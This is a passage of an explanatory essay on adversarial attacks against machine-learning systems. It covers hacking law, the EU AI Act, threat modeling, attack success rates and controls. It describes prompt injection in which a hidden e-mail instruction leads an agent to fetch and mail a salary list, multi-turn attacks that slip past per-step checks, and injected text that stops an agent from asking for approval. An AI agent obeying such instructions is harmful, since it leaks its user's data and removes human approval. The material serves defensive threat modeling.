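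Calo and colleagues warned that a narrow reading of the Act could leave dangerous tricks unpunished, while uncertainty about a broad one could discourage the researchers who find these flaws. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. This reduces the risk of discouraging researchers, but private companies can still sue under the Act. It is also unclear whether someone who tests a chatbot for racist answers is doing security research.

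### Van Buren and open gates

The Supreme Court narrowed the access rules in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held, six to three, that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him. The majority compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down. It left open whether contracts and policies count as gates or only technical barriers do.

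Someone who uploads an adversarial photograph to a public website, or rewords a prompt until a chatbot answers, is using access that is open to every user. After *Van Buren*, this is hard to call unauthorised access unless courts accept that terms of use can withdraw authorisation. Pearce and Landers's method also consisted mostly of reading headers that mail servers had sent back. By contrast, someone who unlocks another person's phone with printed glasses gains access that was closed to him, much as he would with a stolen password.

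Prompt injection is harder to classify. The stranger who made Maria's agent send him the salary list obtained a file he wasn't allowed to see, but the agent opened it using Maria's permissions. A court would have to decide whether he accessed the file server by using her agent.

Two later cases suggest where the line may lie, though neither involved a fooled model. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting data from public web pages was probably not access without authorisation, even though LinkedIn told hiQ to stop. This should help researchers who query a publicly available model. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, a federal judge ruled in December 2024 that NSO, a spyware maker, had violated the Act. NSO had sent crafted messages through WhatsApp's servers to install spyware on people's phones and retrieve their data. Anyone with an account could send messages,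 but that did not entitle NSO to the data. The ruling would help a prosecutor in Maria's case, although NSO exploited a software flaw and the stranger only wrote a persuasive e-mail.

British courts have considered the sender's purpose. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million e-mails to his former employer's server. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server normally consents to receiving e-mail, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that a website's owner likewise doesn't consent to pictures built to mislead its model, although one wrong label is a much smaller harm than a flooded server.

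Prosecutors often don't need a hacking law to charge someone who fools a model. They prosecuted for fraud the man who wore wigs to pass ID.me's identity checks, and someone who alters a stop sign and causes deaths could face a far more serious charge than vandalism. The uncertainty about whether this counts as hacking mainly affects people who get a wrong answer from a model and do nothing further, and there is little reason to prosecute most of them.

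### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that provide AI systems, whether or not the attacker has committed a crime. Under Article 15(5), high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion", using "evasion" in the broad sense.

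The measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the Act doesn't require a model that nobody can fool. But a provider that had never tested its system against adversarial examples would find it hard to argue that its measures were appropriate.

The high-risk category includes credit scoring and many police uses of face recognition, but it omits many of the systems that people attack. Ordinary spam filters are not on the list, and the entry on credit scoring excludes financial fraud detection. The entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so a selfie check like ID.me's would probably fall outside it. Cars have their own approval rules.

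It is also unclear how Article 15(5) applies to the loan applicant who clears his credit card for a week. He is a third party in that he neither provides nor operates the scoring system, and the lender doesn't want him to manipulate his score. But he is free to pay off his own debt, so "unauthorised" is an odd description of what he does.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a lender with an easily fooled scoring model won't be in breach of Article 15, though it may be breaking banking or data-protection rules.

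## What decides the category, and how to build the threat model

Courts may take years to settle whether fooling a model is hacking, but before releasing a system, engineers need to know what an attacker could gain. The table compares ten attacks.

| Attack | Who supplies the input | What they may already do | Use of the output | Whose authority the system acts with | Who suffers | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
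| Malware gets past a scanner | A stranger | Send the employee mail | Blocking or delivering a file | The mail administrator's | The employee and her company | Evasion |
| Printed glasses at a watchlist camera | A passer-by | Walk past | Alerting guards | The operator's | People the guards protect, if anyone | Evasion |
| Printed glasses at a face lock | A stranger | Stand in front of it | Opening the lock | The enrolled person's | The enrolled person | Identity spoofing |
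| Stickers on a stop sign | Anyone on the pavement | Use the street, but not deface signs | Braking | The driver's | Road users | None, if the system is the car alone |
| Forged lidar pulses | Anyone near the road | Use the street | Braking | The driver's | Road users | Signal spoofing |
| An order hidden in an e-mail to an agent | A stranger | Send Maria mail | Choosing tool calls | Maria's | Maria and her company | Elevation of privilege |
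| A comment that sends a forum's digest to spam | A forum member | Post comments | Sorting mail | The recipients' | The recipients | Denial of service |
| A jailbreak | An account holder | Ask the model questions | Answering that user | The user's own | Often people outside the conversation | Misuse |
| The ring attack on KataGo | An opponent | Make legal moves | Choosing KataGo's next move | That of KataGo's side | Whoever wanted KataGo to win | None |
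| An altered picture in a photo album | The album's owner | Upload pictures | Labelling it for her | Her own | Nobody | None |

The printed glasses appear twice because the same mistake stops the watchlist camera from raising an alarm and causes the lock to open. Malware and the glasses have almost nothing in common technically, yet both can count as evasion because both get past something meant to stop them.

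A threat model should therefore record the technique and the category separately. The technique is what the attacker does to the input, such as printing a pattern or adding text to a file. To find the category, an engineer traces the model's output to the action the system takes, then checks whether the attacker was already allowed to cause that action. For example, an employee who fools the face lock on a room she may already enter gains no new access, while a stranger who opens it by passing as her gains the access she has.

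Separate entries for technique and category are also easier to keep up to date. If spammers switch from gradient-based attacks to plain misspellings, only the technique entry changes. If a company starts using its photo-labelling model to control a door, only the category entry changes, from none to identity spoofing.

### Where the rule fits badly

Forged lidar pulses are an exception to the rule, because the attacker has spoofed the sensor as soon as it accepts the pulses, even if the detector discards the false points and the car drives on. Similarly, an intruder who alters an X-ray in a hospital's image store has tampered with a record, regardless of the model's output. Following the output would miss both violations, so the threat model needs a third entry for how the input reached the model.

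| Entry | Intruder at a hospital | Clinic that bills an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A small change to a scan | The same change |
| How the input arrives | Through a stolen password and an unauthorised edit (spoofing and tampering) | Through the clinic's own account, with no breach of access rules |
| What follows from the output | A doctor may treat a healthy patient | The insurer pays for an unnecessary treatment |
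| A control that could help | Signed images and stricter access to the store | An independent check of some claims |

Engineers who leave out this entry can end up protecting the wrong place. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) applies STRIDE to a healthcare system that collects readings from patients at home. It classifies evasion as tampering with the query that carries patient data to the model. Tampering was the natural choice because STRIDE's usual checklist offers only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for a data flow. That category fits an attacker who has broken into the connection. But the readings come from sensors in the patient's home, and encrypting and signing the connection would not stop a patient from giving a sensor a false reading, which doesn't require touching the query.

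Following the output for the stickered stop sign leads to a possible crash but to no STRIDE category. The engineer should leave the category blank and still record the harm, because a blank category does not indicate severity. The ring attack also has a blank category, and its harm is usually a lost game. If the program were playing for money, the category would still be blank, but the loss could be large.

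Jailbreaks pose a different problem because the developer can't track an answer once the user has it. A "misuse" entry should therefore also state who else may have that answer and what it would let the user do.

### From invisible changes to any input at all

An attack also depends on the set of inputs the attacker can submit, called D in the notation for images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguished five such sets in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

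| Permitted input | Who picks the starting point | What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Somebody else | A person can't tell the result from the original | They found no convincing case |
| Content-preserving change | Somebody else | The content stays the same | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | It looks or sounds genuine to a person | A disguise that has to get past a camera and guards |
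| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It carries a certain kind of content or still does its job | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone in private |

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally doesn't need to hide the cropping, because his viewers put up with it to watch the fight.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would realistically have to make changes indistinguishable from the original input, and found none. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, but they can usually make a more obvious change or start from another input. Yet more than fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly, and many of them claimed to improve security.

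Those papers often used the example of a subtly altered stop sign. An attacker who wants a car to miss the sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. The car's designers already have to deal with missing signs, because wind blows signs over.

The limit on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values by a large amount, so the usual limit would forbid it.

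Some of these defences help an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. If a defence raises the model's error rate on such pictures from 4% to 10%, the attacker needs 10 pictures on average instead of 25.

They also tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered only the background, by any amount, so that a person could still read every digit. The defended model classified none of the altered pictures correctly. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six queries. Its designers had never claimed that the defence covered such changes, so these failures are unsurprising, but the defence would have failed a company that bought it to filter prohibited pictures.

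The claim that attackers rarely need invisible changes has held up well. Anyone can see the stickers, the glasses and the written signs that mislead drones. A command hidden in a song only has to sound harmless to a listener who has never heard the original. The altered X-ray comes closest to needing an invisible change, but the intruder could swap in another patient's scan instead.

Research on small changes can still be worthwhile for other reasons. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this critique and the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method, defends it as basic research into how networks behave. The 2014 paper treated small changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, because a small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so researchers can test millions of altered pictures without having anyone label them. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial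 Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) also defend the research, because they think such innocuous changes raise a basic scientific question about what models learn.

Goodfellow and his co-authors hoped that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to realistic ones. By 2018 the best solutions mostly did well on the exact measure their designers had trained for and failed on others.

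A security team can still use these results to show that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is secure. If an attacker can change pixels freely, a model that fails on small changes will fail against him, and one that passes may still fail on larger changes. If the attacker has to print his pattern and show it to a camera, even a failure on small changes proves little, because the camera may not capture them.

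### Five tries at a door and ten frames on a camera

Suppose an office has one camera at its entrance. Its software opens a turnstile for staff and alerts a guard when it recognises a banned visitor. Suppose also that a crafted face succeeds in 30% of independent tries, whether the wearer wants to pass as staff or avoid recognition.

An impersonator has to succeed only once. If the turnstile allows k tries, his chance of getting in is

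1 − 0.7ᵏ,

which is about 83% for five tries and 66% for three. A banned visitor has a much harder task if the camera takes ten pictures of him and a single match alerts the guard. He has to succeed in all ten, and his chance is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%. That is one visitor in 170,000.

On these figures, the turnstile is weak and the watchlist is excellent, although both use the same model. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, as with the stickers on road signs, because ten pictures taken within a second show the same pattern in nearly the same light.

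At the opposite extreme, 30% of patterns fool the software every time and the rest never do. The banned visitor then gets past 30% of the time. The impersonator also gets in 30% of the time if he keeps using one pattern, whether he has three tries or five. In a more realistic case between these extremes, a quarter of patterns might work 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, which still averages 30%.

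| Attacker | Independent tries | Good and bad patterns | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonator, three tries | 66% | 45% | 30% |
| Impersonator, five tries | 83% | 56% | 30% |
| Banned visitor, ten frames | 0.0006% | 8.7% | 30% |

In the middle column, the banned visitor's chance is about 15,000 times what a calculation that assumes independence gives. Whenever some patterns are better than others, assuming independence overstates the danger from an impersonator and understates the danger from a person avoiding recognition.

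An impersonator can bring five unrelated patterns, which raises his chance of success back to 83% even in the all-or-nothing case, but the banned visitor can't change his glasses between frames. Either could test patterns at home on a copy of the model and arrive with one that works, and then a limit on tries would offer little protection.

Repeated attacks on AI agents also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. NIST recommends repeating each attack because the result of a single attempt may be misleading. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repetition raised the average success rate in the US institute's tests from 57% to 80%. With a 57% chance of success each time, just two independent attempts would have reached 82%. NIST also suggests looking at results for each task, which would show an owner the tasks on which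 attacks keep failing.

### Six steps for a threat model

The office entrance can also illustrate how to build a threat model.

1. **Draw the data flow.** The camera sends pictures to the face-matching software, which compares them with staff photographs and a list of banned visitors. One result goes to the turnstile and the other to the guard's screen. If the software replaces old staff photographs with new ones after each successful entry, the diagram needs an arrow for that too, because an impostor's face could end up in an employee's record.
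2. **Mark who controls each input.** Visitors control what the camera sees. The personnel department supplies the staff photographs, and the guards maintain the list of banned visitors.
3. **State the permitted inputs.** While a guard is watching, an attacker needs a face that looks real. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a good mask would serve him better than odd glasses, because it could fool the guard as well. At night, with nobody there, he can hold up a tablet or wear anything he likes.
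4. **Trace each output to an action.** A match with a staff photograph opens the turnstile. A match with a banned visitor puts a message on a screen, and nothing else happens unless the guard reads it.
5. **Name the violated property and the person harmed.** A false staff match violates authentication and lets a stranger use an employee's access. A missed visitor is evasion in the narrow sense. A crafted face that triggers constant false alerts is denial of service against the guard.
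6. **Choose controls, then assume the model fails and trace the actions again.** If a stranger can still reach the server room after one wrong match, the office needs another barrier.

Teams should start the threat model early, while they can still change the design. A Shostack + Friends Blog post criticised Microsoft's 2019 guide for relying heavily on review questions, which could suggest that a security adviser checks the product just before release. The post rephrased some of the questions for the design stage, asking, for example, how the team would know if someone had tampered with its data.

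The category in step 5 helps with the choice of controls in step 6.

| Category | Controls to consider | When they help less |
|---|---|---|
| Identity spoofing | A limit on attempts and a second factor, such as a badge | The attacker has rehearsed on a copy, or has stolen the badge |
| Evasion of a filter | Layers that detect threats in different ways | All the layers rely on the same features |
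| Signal spoofing or altered surroundings | A cross-check with another kind of sensor | The attacker can deceive both sensors |
| Elevation of privilege through an agent | Fewer tools and narrower permissions, enforced outside the model | The task itself needs the dangerous permission |
| Denial of service through false alarms | An easy way to restore blocked items, and limits on what one sender can submit | Many senders work together |
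| Misuse | Stronger abilities only for approved users, and review of suspicious accounts | Another model gives the same help freely |
| Legal moves against a weak policy | Tests with a trained opponent, and human review of unusual cases before payment | The cases look ordinary one at a time |

A second factor can improve security more than a better model can. If one impersonator in 20 also has a stolen badge, the 83% chance of entry falls to about 4%, provided that having a badge is unrelated to having a good pattern. The benefit of requiring the face to match in three frames in a row depends on whether the frames are independent. If they are, the chance per try would fall from 30% to 2.7%, but if one pattern fools every frame, it stays at 30%. A cross-check needs a source of information that the same trick doesn't affect. Gilmer and colleagues note that Apple's Face ID uses a depth map of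 the face as well as a picture.

Some controls don't change the model. For hidden voice commands, Gilmer and colleagues suggest having the device notify its owner whenever it receives a command. An attacker could still make a purchase, but the owner could cancel it.

Human review works only if the reviewer has something to check and time to check it. If a face recognition system mistakes an intruder for a member of staff, a guard may notice the error when the screen shows the stored photograph next to the live picture, but will let the intruder through if it shows only a green light.

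### When a robust model is worth its cost

Most of the controls in the table don't change the model. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should try such measures before training a robust model, one that adversarial examples can't easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the result usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

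They compare the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Write A for the normal model's accuracy, p for the share of inputs that are attacks and z for the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model does better only when

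z < A · p.

If the company's current model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model would cause more errors than it prevents if its accuracy were below 94.05%, a drop of more than 0.95 percentage points.

Robust training also has to prevent enough losses to cover its own cost. Suppose it costs $500,000 and the model makes a million decisions. If the training lowers accuracy by half a point, the company avoids a net 4,500 errors, so the training pays for itself only if each error costs more than about $111. If it lowers accuracy by a full point, the company ends up with 500 more errors than before.

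These results change sharply if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs r times as much, the same comparison gives

z < r · p · A / (1 − p + r · p).

For r = 10, the company can accept a loss of 8.7 points instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues accept that such ratios occur. A borrower whom a lender approves by mistake may still repay, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

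To estimate p, Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully check a random sample of predictions. If a company checks 300 and finds no attack, attacks probably make up less than about 1% of its inputs. However, p is zero for an attack that nobody has discovered, and it may jump within days after someone publishes a method. Raff and colleagues allow for long-term change, expecting that fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in as companies fix their other weaknesses.

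They also reviewed eight attacks that others had presented as real or practical. In the most expensive one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The proposed remedy is to register people in person and give them a cryptographic key for signing invoices. A sound that defeats speaker verification would be much less useful to an attacker if a bank accepted calls only from a registered phone.

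The Cylance bypass is the exception, because the company sold its scanner to home users and anyone could take it apart and study the model. Raff and colleagues considered a robust model one of the few workable defences in that case. They also recommend robust models for banks, for companies whose models other firms build into their own products, and for governments, which face hostile states with large budgets. A company that has leaked its model or training data may also need one.

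The argument is persuasive for a face check or a voice login, where a badge or a registered phone can provide much of the security. It is weaker where Raff and colleagues call attacks with full knowledge of the model "impractical", a rating based on their own judgement. They reason that an intruder who could steal the model would have easier ways to do harm. But a company that builds its product on a model anyone can download gives attackers that knowledge without a break-in. Such companies may belong in the same category as Cylance even if they have never lost any data.

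### Threat models for AI agents

None of the eight cases involves an AI agent, but the advice to look beyond the model also applies well to agents. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that threat models often don't adequately cover what an agent is permitted to do.

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three published threat-modeling methods to one company's software, which reads customers' e-mails and attachments and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications. Two methods flagged prompt injection in all four processes that use a language model, but the third, based on STRIDE, missed it. None of the three found "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than it needs) or "improper output handling" (passing a model's output to other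 software without proper checks).

This was a single system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which risks. Still, the methods had a recognisable gap. They covered the model's inputs but largely left out what happens to its output, which is the fourth step in the procedure above. In this company's case, an engineer could ask whether an instruction in one customer's attachment might put another customer's figures into a report.

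Agents also make the diagram harder to draw. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight zones of trust and treats data that stays within a zone as safe. This is a normal way to keep an analysis manageable, but it is risky if a zone contains untrusted text from outside, such as a stranger's e-mail that the agent has copied into its notes.

*Every Component Passed Review*, a set of slides from the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, describes an agent whose parts all look secure. The software filters retrieved documents, controls access to the model and checks permissions for each tool. But the agent works in a loop, in which the model reads each result and then chooses the next action. An attacker can spread an attack over several turns that each pass their own check, as when Maria's agent fetched the salary list and then mailed it. The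 threat model therefore has to trace sequences of actions as well as single ones.

One practical approach is to focus on the points where outside data can lead to a privileged action. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, did this for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer. At each trust boundary, they asked what data an attacker controls, what privileged operation follows and which component stands between them. They turned the answers into rules for finding flaws in the agent's code. On 217 published flaws that they had not used to write the rules, one code scanner's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8% and another's from 13.8% to 75.1%.

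The rules came from earlier flaws in the same project, so they may work less well on other agents. In a first trial on live code, they also produced many results that people had to sort by hand. Zhang and colleagues left out denial of service and repudiation for reasons specific to auditing code. A company that borrows their list should add both back, because Maria may have to prove that she didn't send the salary list.

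*ASTRIDE* (2025) mixes technique with category by adding a seventh category to STRIDE, "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", for prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and similar threats. The new category is a useful reminder for engineers who have never seen a prompt injection, but it would be much less useful as the only entry in a report. A hidden instruction that leaks salaries and one that deletes appointments would get the same label, although they harm different people and need different controls.

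In its guidance on threat modelling for AI applications, Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary and tells teams to record where the system requires human approval and how it enforces this. If the model decides when to ask Maria for approval, an attacker can use a hidden instruction to stop it from asking. The software that carries out the tool calls should therefore hold any message to an outside address until she approves it, and should show her the actual address and attachment instead of the model's description of them.
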